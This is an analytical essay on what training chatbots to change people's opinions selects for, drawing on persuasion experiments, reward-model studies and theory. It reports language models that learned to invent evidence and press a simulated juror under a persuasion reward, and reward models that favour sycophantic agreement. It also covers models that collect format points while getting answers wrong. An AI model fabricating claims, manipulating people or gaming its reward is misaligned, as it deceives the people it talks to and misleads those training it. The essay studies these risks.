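Rewards for approval and for persuasion can conflict, most clearly when a reply agrees with the user. Fein and colleagues added a wrong answer to the user's question and tested whether reward models then favoured replies that agreed with it. The models did so between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they had scored correctly without the suggestion. A chatbot trained on such scores would tend to tell an Eastmere resident who hates the bus lanes that she is right. She might approve of the reply, but it would fail under a reward for changing her mind, because it would do nothing to persuade her to support the lanes.

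A confident tone creates no such conflict, since a chatbot can sound sure whichever side it takes. The tone could therefore persist if training rewarded changed opinions instead of approval, but only if it does change opinions. A reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues trained could help test whether it does.

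## What training on changed opinions selects for

When researchers used a reward model to pick whichever reply should change people's political opinions most, chatbots became more persuasive. They also tended to make more factual claims and get more of them wrong. This partly supports the evidence view. But the extra claims account for only a small part of the reward model's gain, and the researchers did not measure whether it also favoured replies that were easier to read, more confident or more precise. In another experiment, AI conversations lost most of their effect when the facts were removed.

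### The largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 people, or 76,977 participants if those who took part more than once are counted each time. They talked with 19 language models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable at the time. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results are a better guide to how persuasion methods compare than to how persuasive today's chatbots are.

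Each participant considered one of 707 political positions, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then talked with a model for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, and answered the same questions again.

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on the 100-point scale. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. In Henderson and colleagues' trivia experiment, about a fifth of the effect of repetition remained after a month. The comparison is loose, because one experiment measured opinions and the other measured how true people thought statements were, but it fits Petty and Cacioppo's claim that attitudes based on arguments last longer.

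### Two ways of training for persuasion

In the first method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models (ones anyone can download and modify) to imitate 9,270 conversations, selected because people had changed their minds more than their background and starting opinion would predict.

The second method was best-of-k selection. At each turn, the reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations, chose one reply from 12 candidates, or from 20 in the third experiment.

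| Method | Models | Extra opinion change (points) | Extra claims per conversation | Change in share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Open | 0.26, not significant | 0.42 | +4.9 |
| Reward model | Open | 2.32 | 1.15 | −2.2 |
| Reward model | Commercial, second experiment | −0.08, not significant | 0.11, not significant | −1.2, not significant |
| Reward model | Commercial, third experiment | 0.80 | 0.32, not significant | −0.3, not significant |

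The open models moved opinions by 7.3 points without this training, so a gain of 2.32 points is large. The training raised one small model's effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models moved opinions by 9.8 points without it and gained an average of only 0.63 points across the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts were more alike, so the reward model had less variety to choose from.

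The reward model also had to choose among drafts that followed the same instructions. If the instructions were to tell stories, for example, every draft was an attempt at storytelling. Such drafts probably differ more in wording and detail than in overall approach, so surface cues should have had a good chance to influence the choice.

Training models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations gives weak evidence against the view that tone is an easy route to persuasion. Language models can easily copy tone, so if the conversations had shared a winning tone, imitating them should have made the models more persuasive. But how far someone's opinion moves also depends on that person, so many of the conversations may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote.

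Ordinary training by a developer made a bigger difference than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The newer version also made more claims, and a smaller share of them were accurate. OpenAI has not published how it changed the training, so it is unclear whether rewarding approval was the cause.

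### Facts compared with other strategies

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Across the experiments, models told to use information moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The table shows opinion change in the third experiment, relative to that basic instruction.

| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Difference in opinion change (points) |
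|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any mix of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Be as persuasive as you can | 4.3 | – |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8, not significant |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Listen first, then argue | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Strategies with higher information density were generally more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, though with only eight strategies the plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change (0.23 to 0.38). Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that differences in model, training and instruction could account for, and 75% for commercial models alone.

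Models that tried to show that other people agreed were an exception. They made 7.7 more claims than models with the basic instruction, which at 0.30 points each should have added 2.3 points, but they were 0.9 points less persuasive. A likely reason is that these claims were less relevant. For example, "Most people in Eastmere support the bus lanes" is a checkable claim, but it doesn't show whether buses run faster.

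The instruction to use information also told models to break complex information into digestible pieces, use analogies to make abstract ideas concrete, and present new information "clearly and authoritatively". This may have made their writing clearer and more confident, and the request for data points may have led to more exact figures. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes in style and figures from the effect of the facts.

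Counting claims has a similar problem, because a confident, exact writer could get a higher count than a cautious one with the same information. "Waiting times fell by 19.7%" is easy to check, whereas "waiting times may have improved somewhat" barely counts as a claim. Because writing style might bias the count, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using participants' ratings of how much they felt they had learned. The results were much the same, but text that is easy to follow could also make people feel they have learned more.

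### How much the extra claims explain

Hackenburg and colleagues do not calculate how much of the reward model's gain came from extra claims, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For open models, 1.15 extra claims at 0.30 points each come to about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. For commercial models in the third experiment, 0.32 extra claims come to about 0.10 points of the 0.80-point gain.

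The figure of 0.30 comes from comparing strategies, and nobody has shown that adding a single claim to a conversation has that effect. But for extra claims to explain the whole gain, each would have to be worth about 2 points, and the 17.5 extra claims in information-based conversations should then have added 35 points instead of 2.8.

About 2 points therefore remain unexplained for open models. The reward model may have selected replies with more relevant facts, better responses to people's objections, or better wording. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, 2 points would be a d of only about 0.08, so even a weak effect of style could account for the difference.

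Participants' ratings of how much they had learned explain more of the gain. The reward model raised these ratings by 3.28 points on a 100-point scale, and each point was associated with 0.40 points more opinion change, which comes to about 1.3 points of the 2.32-point gain. This could mean that the reward model chose facts that were more informative, but not many more of them. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and changing their minds may have made them more inclined to say they had learned a lot.

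### Whether dense claims are better arguments or another cue

If information density is only a surface cue, false statistics should persuade people as well as true ones.

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It judged 81% of the claims accurate, but the more persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. The researchers also predicted how persuasive each conversation would be, based on the model, training and instruction used, and selected the 500 with the highest predictions. Those conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points. In the preprint, 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate (30.0% in the accepted version), compared with 16.0% on average.

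False claims might have made these conversations more persuasive, or they might be a side effect of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply. To find out, the researchers told one open model to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use information, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

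A comparison of all the conditions is more informative, and it shows no link between inaccurate claims and greater persuasion in any experiment once the total number of claims was held constant. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more opinion change, and each additional inaccurate claim with 0.30 points less than that, or almost none. In the second, inaccurate claims also seemed to be associated with less opinion change than accurate ones, but the difference was not significant.

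The results for individual models point the same way. These are from the third experiment, when each model had instructions to use information:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate | Opinion change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

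Grok-3 made more than three times as many claims as the older GPT-4o but moved opinions by only 1.4 points more. If persuasion depended only on the number of claims, Grok-3 should have been the most persuasive model. Its false claims may have been less convincing, or people may have stopped taking in new claims after the first twenty or so. Grok-3 also differs from the other models in many ways besides accuracy.

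These findings don't show that people can recognise a false claim, because a model that gets its facts wrong may also choose less relevant facts and explain them badly, and readers may be responding to that. When Jones and colleagues had the same model argue for both true and false answers, it persuaded people about equally well unless they learned the correct answer afterwards. Together, the results suggest that what the claims say matters as well as how many there are, but that claims don't have to be true to persuade.

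### Conversations without the facts

A more direct way to measure what facts contribute is to remove them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true, and discussed it with a GPT-4 model that argued against it. In the first experiment, 1,290 people had one of several versions of this conversation, including these six:

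| Version | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The conversation was presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, persuasion without facts, differed detectably from the ordinary conversation, and even its 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate the effect. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked with an AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Subtracting those 1.4 points from each result leaves a fall of 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 with them.

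This is some of the best evidence against a large effect of fluent wording by itself. A language model still writes smoothly when it has to avoid facts, yet the conversations lost about two thirds of their effect, or three quarters after that subtraction. However, the model also had to give up reasoned argument, and it told far more stories and appealed more to empathy. The experiment shows that fluent prose is a poor substitute for facts and reasoning, but it can't show whether fluent prose makes facts more persuasive.

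The short replies raise doubts about predicting persuasion from the number of claims. They cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and from 26.2 claims to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, belief should have fallen by about 2.6 points less than in the ordinary conversation. It fell by slightly more, and the plausible range for the difference, from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, excludes 2.6 points less. The 0.30 figure comes from British political opinions and may not apply to American conspiracy beliefs. Shorter replies are also easier to read, which might have made up for the missing claims.

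Costello and colleagues warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. This should have weakened the confidence heuristic. The warning made no detectable difference, which suggests the AI's influence didn't depend much on seeming neutral. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so the warning could still have removed a smaller effect of confidence.

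Using data from an earlier experiment, Costello and colleagues also found that the conversations worked better on people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in this trait. If surface cues caused most of the effect, there would be no obvious reason for these people to be more persuadable.

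These results may not apply to political persuasion, for two reasons. Evidence clearly contradicts many popular conspiracy theories, so the AI usually had good arguments available, whereas a chatbot campaigning for a weak case may not. The experiments also measured how true participants rated claims, rather than their opinions about policy.

### Models trained on simulated listeners

Training the chatbot itself takes many more conversations than selecting among its drafts, so researchers often use another language model as the listener. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, a London court. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a second model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change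 in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

The juror in the harder version began at 10%. The smaller of the two main models tested raised this to about 59% before training and about 96% after 100 steps of training. It also learned to invent evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. Training also made pressure more common, in phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

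Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce whichever appeared first. Some of the fabrication also seems to have been unintentional, because the models became worse at recognising their own inventions as training went on.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted points from the reward whenever the prosecutor used a dishonest or coercive strategy. This penalty cut the use of such strategies by more than half, but the smaller model's persuasiveness rose by only 27%, compared with about 75% in the original training. Models taught to detect fabricated claims became almost perfect at it but used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before.

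These results are closer to the evidence view than to the easy-route view, since the models changed their claims, not just their wording. But Wei and colleagues tracked broad strategies and did not test whether the prose also became easier to read or the figures more exact. The juror may also have weaknesses that people don't share. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion, so training a model on real people might reward invented evidence less.

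A reward based only on the final result also doesn't show which parts of a conversation changed the listener's mind. If a chatbot persuades an Eastmere resident after citing a bus survey, telling a joke and sounding sure throughout, training reinforces all three, whichever of them worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* by measuring a simulated listener's state of mind after every turn, using the probabilities that the listening model assigns to possible answers. This would help an optimiser tell which turns worked, but it couldn't separate the effect of the survey from that of the confident tone if both came in the same turn.

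## Whether an optimiser would find surface cues before better arguments

Whether an optimiser finds surface cues first depends on the chatbot's existing style and the amount of training data. If a chatbot already writes fluently and confidently, selecting among its drafts should make them more persuasive through better content than through extra polish. But a reward model with only a few dozen conversations on each topic could learn which tone works long before it learns which arguments work. Researchers have not yet tracked the order in which a persuasion optimiser learns these features, so the case for either order relies on calculation and on evidence from other kinds of training.

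### What makes a feature easy to find

A feature of a message can be easy to find in four different senses:

- It costs little to produce. Changing "about a fifth" to "19.7%" takes a few keystrokes, whereas finding a good survey of Eastmere's bus waits might take a researcher an afternoon.
- Its effect shows up after little feedback. A large effect stands out after a hundred conversations, and a tiny one may need tens of thousands.
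- It varies among the candidate replies. An optimiser can't select for confidence if every draft sounds equally confident.
- Its effect lasts until someone measures it. A cue that fades within a week earns nothing from an optimiser scored on opinion a month later.

The easy-route view relies mostly on surface cues taking less effort to produce than better arguments, and language models have nearly closed that gap. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders because it can produce large quantities of information almost instantly. A model can now easily produce claims that look like evidence, whether or not they are true, but accuracy still takes effort because somebody has to check any survey it cites.

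### How much feedback an optimiser needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a message, the sample-size formula used earlier for concrete wording simplifies to

people per version = 15.7 / d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The table applies the formula to average effects from O'Keefe and Hoeken's review.

| Change to the message | d | People needed per version |
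|---|---|---|
| More evidence | 0.46 | 74 |
| Stronger arguments | 0.39 | 105 |
| Vivid presentation | 0.30 | 170 |
| A typical choice | 0.20 | 390 |
| Rhetorical questions instead of statements | 0.12 | 1,100 |
| More intense language | 0.036 | 12,000 |

Intense language takes almost no effort to write, but detecting its average effect requires about 160 times as many people as detecting the effect of more evidence.

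The effects vary widely around these averages. Across the range that O'Keefe and Hoeken expect in new settings, detecting the effect of more evidence could take anywhere from about 20 to 2,450 people per version. Detecting the effect of intense language might take only 70 per version in an unusually favourable setting.

An optimiser can also act without being sure which version is better. If it tests each version on 100 people and keeps whichever scores higher, it will correctly choose the version with more evidence more than 99% of the time, and the version with intense language about 60% of the time. Over thousands of such tests, though, even that slight edge would push its messages towards intense language.

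An effect is harder to detect after a delay, especially if it fades quickly. If the average effect of more evidence faded to 40% of its original size after a month, roughly as the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations did, detecting it then would take about 460 people per version. If the effect of repetition (d = 0.37) faded to a fifth, as it did in the trivia experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the number needed would rise from 115 to about 2,900. These figures combine different outcomes, so they illustrate how a delay raises the number of people needed but don't predict the result of a particular test.

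### What selection among drafts gains

Detection matters when an optimiser is learning what works. When it uses that knowledge to choose among drafts, the variation between the drafts matters too. If scores and true effects both follow bell curves, best-of-k selection should beat a randomly chosen draft by

expected gain = ρ × σ × m

Here ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the drafts' true effects, and σ is the standard deviation of those effects. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations the best of k random draws lies above the average. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20.

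Suppose that differences in claims make the Eastmere chatbot's drafts vary by 0.6 points of opinion change, while differences in tone make them vary by only 0.1 points because every draft already sounds confident. Suppose also that claims and tone vary independently, and that ρ is one third. The variances then add, so the total spread is √(0.6² + 0.1²), or about 0.61 points. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with equal spreads for claims and tone.

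| | Every draft sounds confident | Tone varies as much as claims |
|---|---|---|
| Spread due to claims (points) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Spread due to tone (points) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total spread (points) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Expected gain per reply (points) | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Share of the gain due to claims | 97% | 50% |
| Share of the gain due to tone | 3% | 50% |

Each feature contributes to the gain in proportion to its share of the variance, so a feature with six times the spread contributes 36 times as much. The gain grows with the square of the spread because a feature that affects the outcome more has more influence on which draft is chosen, and each step up in that feature also improves the outcome more.

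The spreads are invented, but the total gain is realistic. If the gains from seven replies add up, 0.33 points per reply comes to 2.3 points per conversation, close to the 2.32 points that Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model added for open models. For commercial models in their third experiment, with 20 drafts and a gain of 0.80 points, the same calculation implies a total spread of about 0.18 points if the reward model was equally accurate. That fits their suggestion that commercial models' drafts were more alike, but we can't tell from this how much of the remaining variation came from tone.

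#### When the reward model overrates tone

The calculation assumes that the reward model gives tone the correct weight. Reward models trained on human approval tend to penalise hedging too heavily, and one trained on opinion change could have a similar bias. If it gave tone five times the correct weight in the case where every draft sounds confident, and its other errors stayed the same, tone would account for about 12% of the gain. But measured in standard deviations across drafts, the selected replies would shift almost as far towards a confident tone (0.43) as towards more persuasive claims (0.52).

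An optimiser's output can therefore become noticeably more confident even when confidence contributes little to its success. The same could happen if drafts with more facts also tended to sound more confident, because selecting for facts would then also select for a confident tone.

#### More drafts

Going from 12 drafts to 512 takes 43 times as much writing but doesn't quite double m. Generating more drafts can also make the reward model less reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports this for best-of-k selection on reasoning problems. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

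Their explanation is that a larger pool contains more unusual replies, which the reward model is more likely to score wrongly, so the highest score increasingly goes to a reply it has overrated. Subtracting points from replies that were unusual for the reward model kept accuracy at 81.1% on the school problems. A persuasion optimiser that chose from hundreds of drafts without such a correction might increasingly favour wording that its reward model overrated.

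Best-of-k selection is also limited to replies the original model could already write, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Its chance of finding a rare reply therefore depends on how often the model writes one and how many drafts it makes. If one draft in a hundred contains an excellent argument for the bus lanes, a set of 12 has an 11% chance of including it, and a set of 20 has an 18% chance. A clear, confident reply is much easier to find, but selecting for those qualities gains nothing if all 12 drafts already have them.

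### Why a fluent model has less to gain from sounding fluent

Training the model itself has a similar limit. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study why training on human preferences can make chatbots more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. Their mathematics applies to any feature that a reply either has or lacks. The change in how common the feature is depends on the difference in reward between replies with and without it, multiplied by the share of replies that have it and by the share that don't. If nearly all replies have the feature, or nearly none do, this product is close to zero.

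In the earlier example, training raised a chatbot's share of plain answers from 50% to 92%. If another chatbot already gives plain answers 98% of the time, the same training raises its share to 99.8%. The reward for plain answers is the same in both cases, but the second chatbot's share can rise by at most 2 percentage points.

This limit applies to each cue separately. A chatbot can sound sure in every draft and still vary in how often it repeats its main claim or gives an exact figure. Repetition may be the more promising of these for a persuader, because there is better evidence for its effect on rated truth than for the effects of the other cues. Once every draft sounds sure, there is reason to expect an optimiser to move on from tone, but it could turn to another cue before it reached better arguments.

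Research on political messages offers some evidence on whether the effects of content vary more than the effects of style. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) wrote 336 short arguments about 12 British policy issues, basing many of them on speeches in Parliament. Each argument used one of 14 kinds of appeal, such as citing an expert body, attacking opponents' motives or comparing Britain with another country. In an online survey, 3,317 people saw pairs of arguments and said which was more persuasive.

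Persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same kind than between the averages for different kinds. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways and among the least persuasive for closing large shops on Boxing Day. Blumenau and Lauderdale also measured features of the wording and found that longer arguments were somewhat more persuasive. They found only weak evidence that readable arguments were more persuasive, and no clear effect of using more numbers and words about quantity.

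People's ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for changes of opinion, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with 6,600 people. Some read the highest-rated arguments for a policy alongside the lowest-rated arguments against it, and others read the reverse. Support for a sugar tax differed by 19 percentage points between the two groups. Choosing the right argument can therefore matter a great deal, which makes the larger spread for claims in the worked example more plausible. However, the weak result for readability comes from comparing different arguments by politicians. An experiment that rewrote the same argument in easier words might find a larger effect.

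### What models learn first

The selection formula describes how much each feature is worth, but a model could still learn a less valuable feature sooner. The clearest example comes from experiments on mathematics. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared a model rewarded for correct answers with one rewarded only for laying out its solution properly. For the first 15 training steps, the two improved about equally at solving problems, and learning the format accounted for about 85% of that early improvement. The model rewarded only for format had gained almost nothing more after 100 steps.

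*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined the internal features of models during short training runs on maths problems. The features that grew with the reward were mainly those for paragraph breaks, headings and the start of each reasoning step. The models became much better at putting answers in a form that a strict marking program would accept, but their accuracy under more lenient marking changed only modestly.

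These results support the easy-route view's claim about search order, provided the model's presentation still has room to improve. A maths model can lose marks for correct work if the program can't find its answer, so better formatting raises its score immediately. A chatbot that already writes clear paragraphs is past that stage. Presentation might therefore improve before content, but mostly during developers' ordinary training, before anyone rewards the chatbot for persuasion.

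Whether an optimiser finds surface cues first also depends on whether presentation earns a reward by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to collect points for format while getting the problem wrong. The fix was to multiply the format score by the correctness score instead of adding them. If good format is worth 0.2 points and a correct answer 1 point, a well-formatted wrong answer scores 0.2 when the scores are added and 0 when they are multiplied.

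If a chatbot is rewarded for changing opinions, a confident tone raises its reward only to the extent that it changes readers' opinions, or that the reward model predicts it will. Developers could also make the reward depend on accuracy by counting a change of opinion only if the chatbot's claims passed a fact check. That would remove the benefit of false statistics, but the optimiser could still present true ones in whatever tone worked best.

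#### Why an obvious feature can beat a useful one

Some theory also supports the idea that models learn obvious features first. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, proved under simplifying assumptions that, in a common form of preference training, a model can learn a preference faster when the preferred and rejected examples are further apart in its internal representation. When they trained Llama-2, an open language model, on two preferences at once, it also improved faster on the more distinguishable one.

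A model may easily distinguish a hedged sentence from a plain one, whereas a flawed bus survey can look almost identical to a sound one. If so, a model in preference training would learn to avoid hedges before it learned to avoid flawed surveys. But Im and Li trained their model to answer yes or no to statements about personality and beliefs, so they did not test this case.

Obvious features can displace more useful ones. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave neural networks artificial data with two clues to the right answer. The first clue was right 90% of the time and the second 85%, but the second clue's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the stronger signal more than the best use of the data would justify, and this bias was greater in deeper networks. Networks without the non-linear steps that modern models depend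 on were relatively unbiased.

If tone is the stronger signal in a conversation, a reward model might overrate it in the same way. But Hermann and colleagues worked with artificial data and images. A reward model built from a large language model has already learned a lot about arguments, which could make it much easier for it to detect how good a reason is.

### Where the simple calculation could fail

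#### Learning from many topics at once

The strongest reason to expect an optimiser to find surface cues first is that a reward model's training data are spread thinly across issues. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, an average of only about 80 per issue. Most issues had fewer, because one whole round of conversations covered only ten issues.

If a confident tone appeared in half of all the conversations, comparing the two halves would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.024. A particular argument about bus lanes that appeared in half of 80 conversations on the topic would need an effect of about d = 0.63 to have the same chance of detection. These comparisons could therefore detect a tiny benefit from tone but miss a substantial benefit from the best argument on a single issue.

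But good arguments also have features in common. A reward model could learn that people respond to a relevant statistic or a direct answer to their objection, and apply this to issues outside its training data. Pooling data from many topics favours features that transfer between them, such as a confident tone or more evidence, over arguments whose strength depends on the details of one issue. Blumenau and Lauderdale's results suggest that those details matter a lot.

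#### Cues that work only with evidence

Adding up separate effects also means assuming that tone has the same effect whatever the content. Blumenau and Lauderdale made a similar assumption when they combined arguments, and did not test for interactions. Suppose instead that a confident tone makes any message 5% more persuasive. It would add 0.5 points to a conversation that moves opinion by 10 points with good evidence, but only 0.1 points to one that moves opinion by 2 points without it. An optimiser would then gain little from adjusting tone until it had found good evidence.

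A confident tone could also make a weak case less persuasive by drawing attention to a claim that readers know is false. The optimiser would then have to learn when to sound confident, which takes more data than learning to sound confident all the time.

#### Audiences that adapt

An optimiser with many users can find a cue faster than those users can learn to distrust it. Detecting the average effect of intense language takes about 24,000 people in total, which a chatbot with a million suitable conversations a day could reach in about 35 minutes. A single user might have to check dozens of answers to notice that the chatbot's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. The valid-cue view is therefore a better guide to which cues last than to which ones an optimiser finds first.

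### When each view would be right

The conditions below favour one order or the other. Several can hold at once and pull in opposite directions.

| | Surface cues come first if | Better arguments come first if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The case is weak and fact checks rule out invented support | The model can supply relevant claims in seconds |
| Feedback | The data are thin on each topic and the reward model judges arguments poorly | The data are plentiful, or lessons about good evidence transfer between topics |
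| Variation | Drafts differ more in style than in content | Drafts all sound fluent and sure but make different points |
| Duration | The score comes straight after the conversation | The score comes weeks later |

Researchers can control how the drafts an optimiser chooses from differ. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that their reward model would do better if it could choose among drafts written under different instructions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation on average when instructed to give facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, so mixing instructions would give the optimiser drafts that vary much more in content. Drafts with the same facts but different tones would instead limit it to selecting on how the facts are presented.

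The valid-cue view is right only if users find out when the chatbot was wrong and the optimiser keeps learning from their latest reactions.
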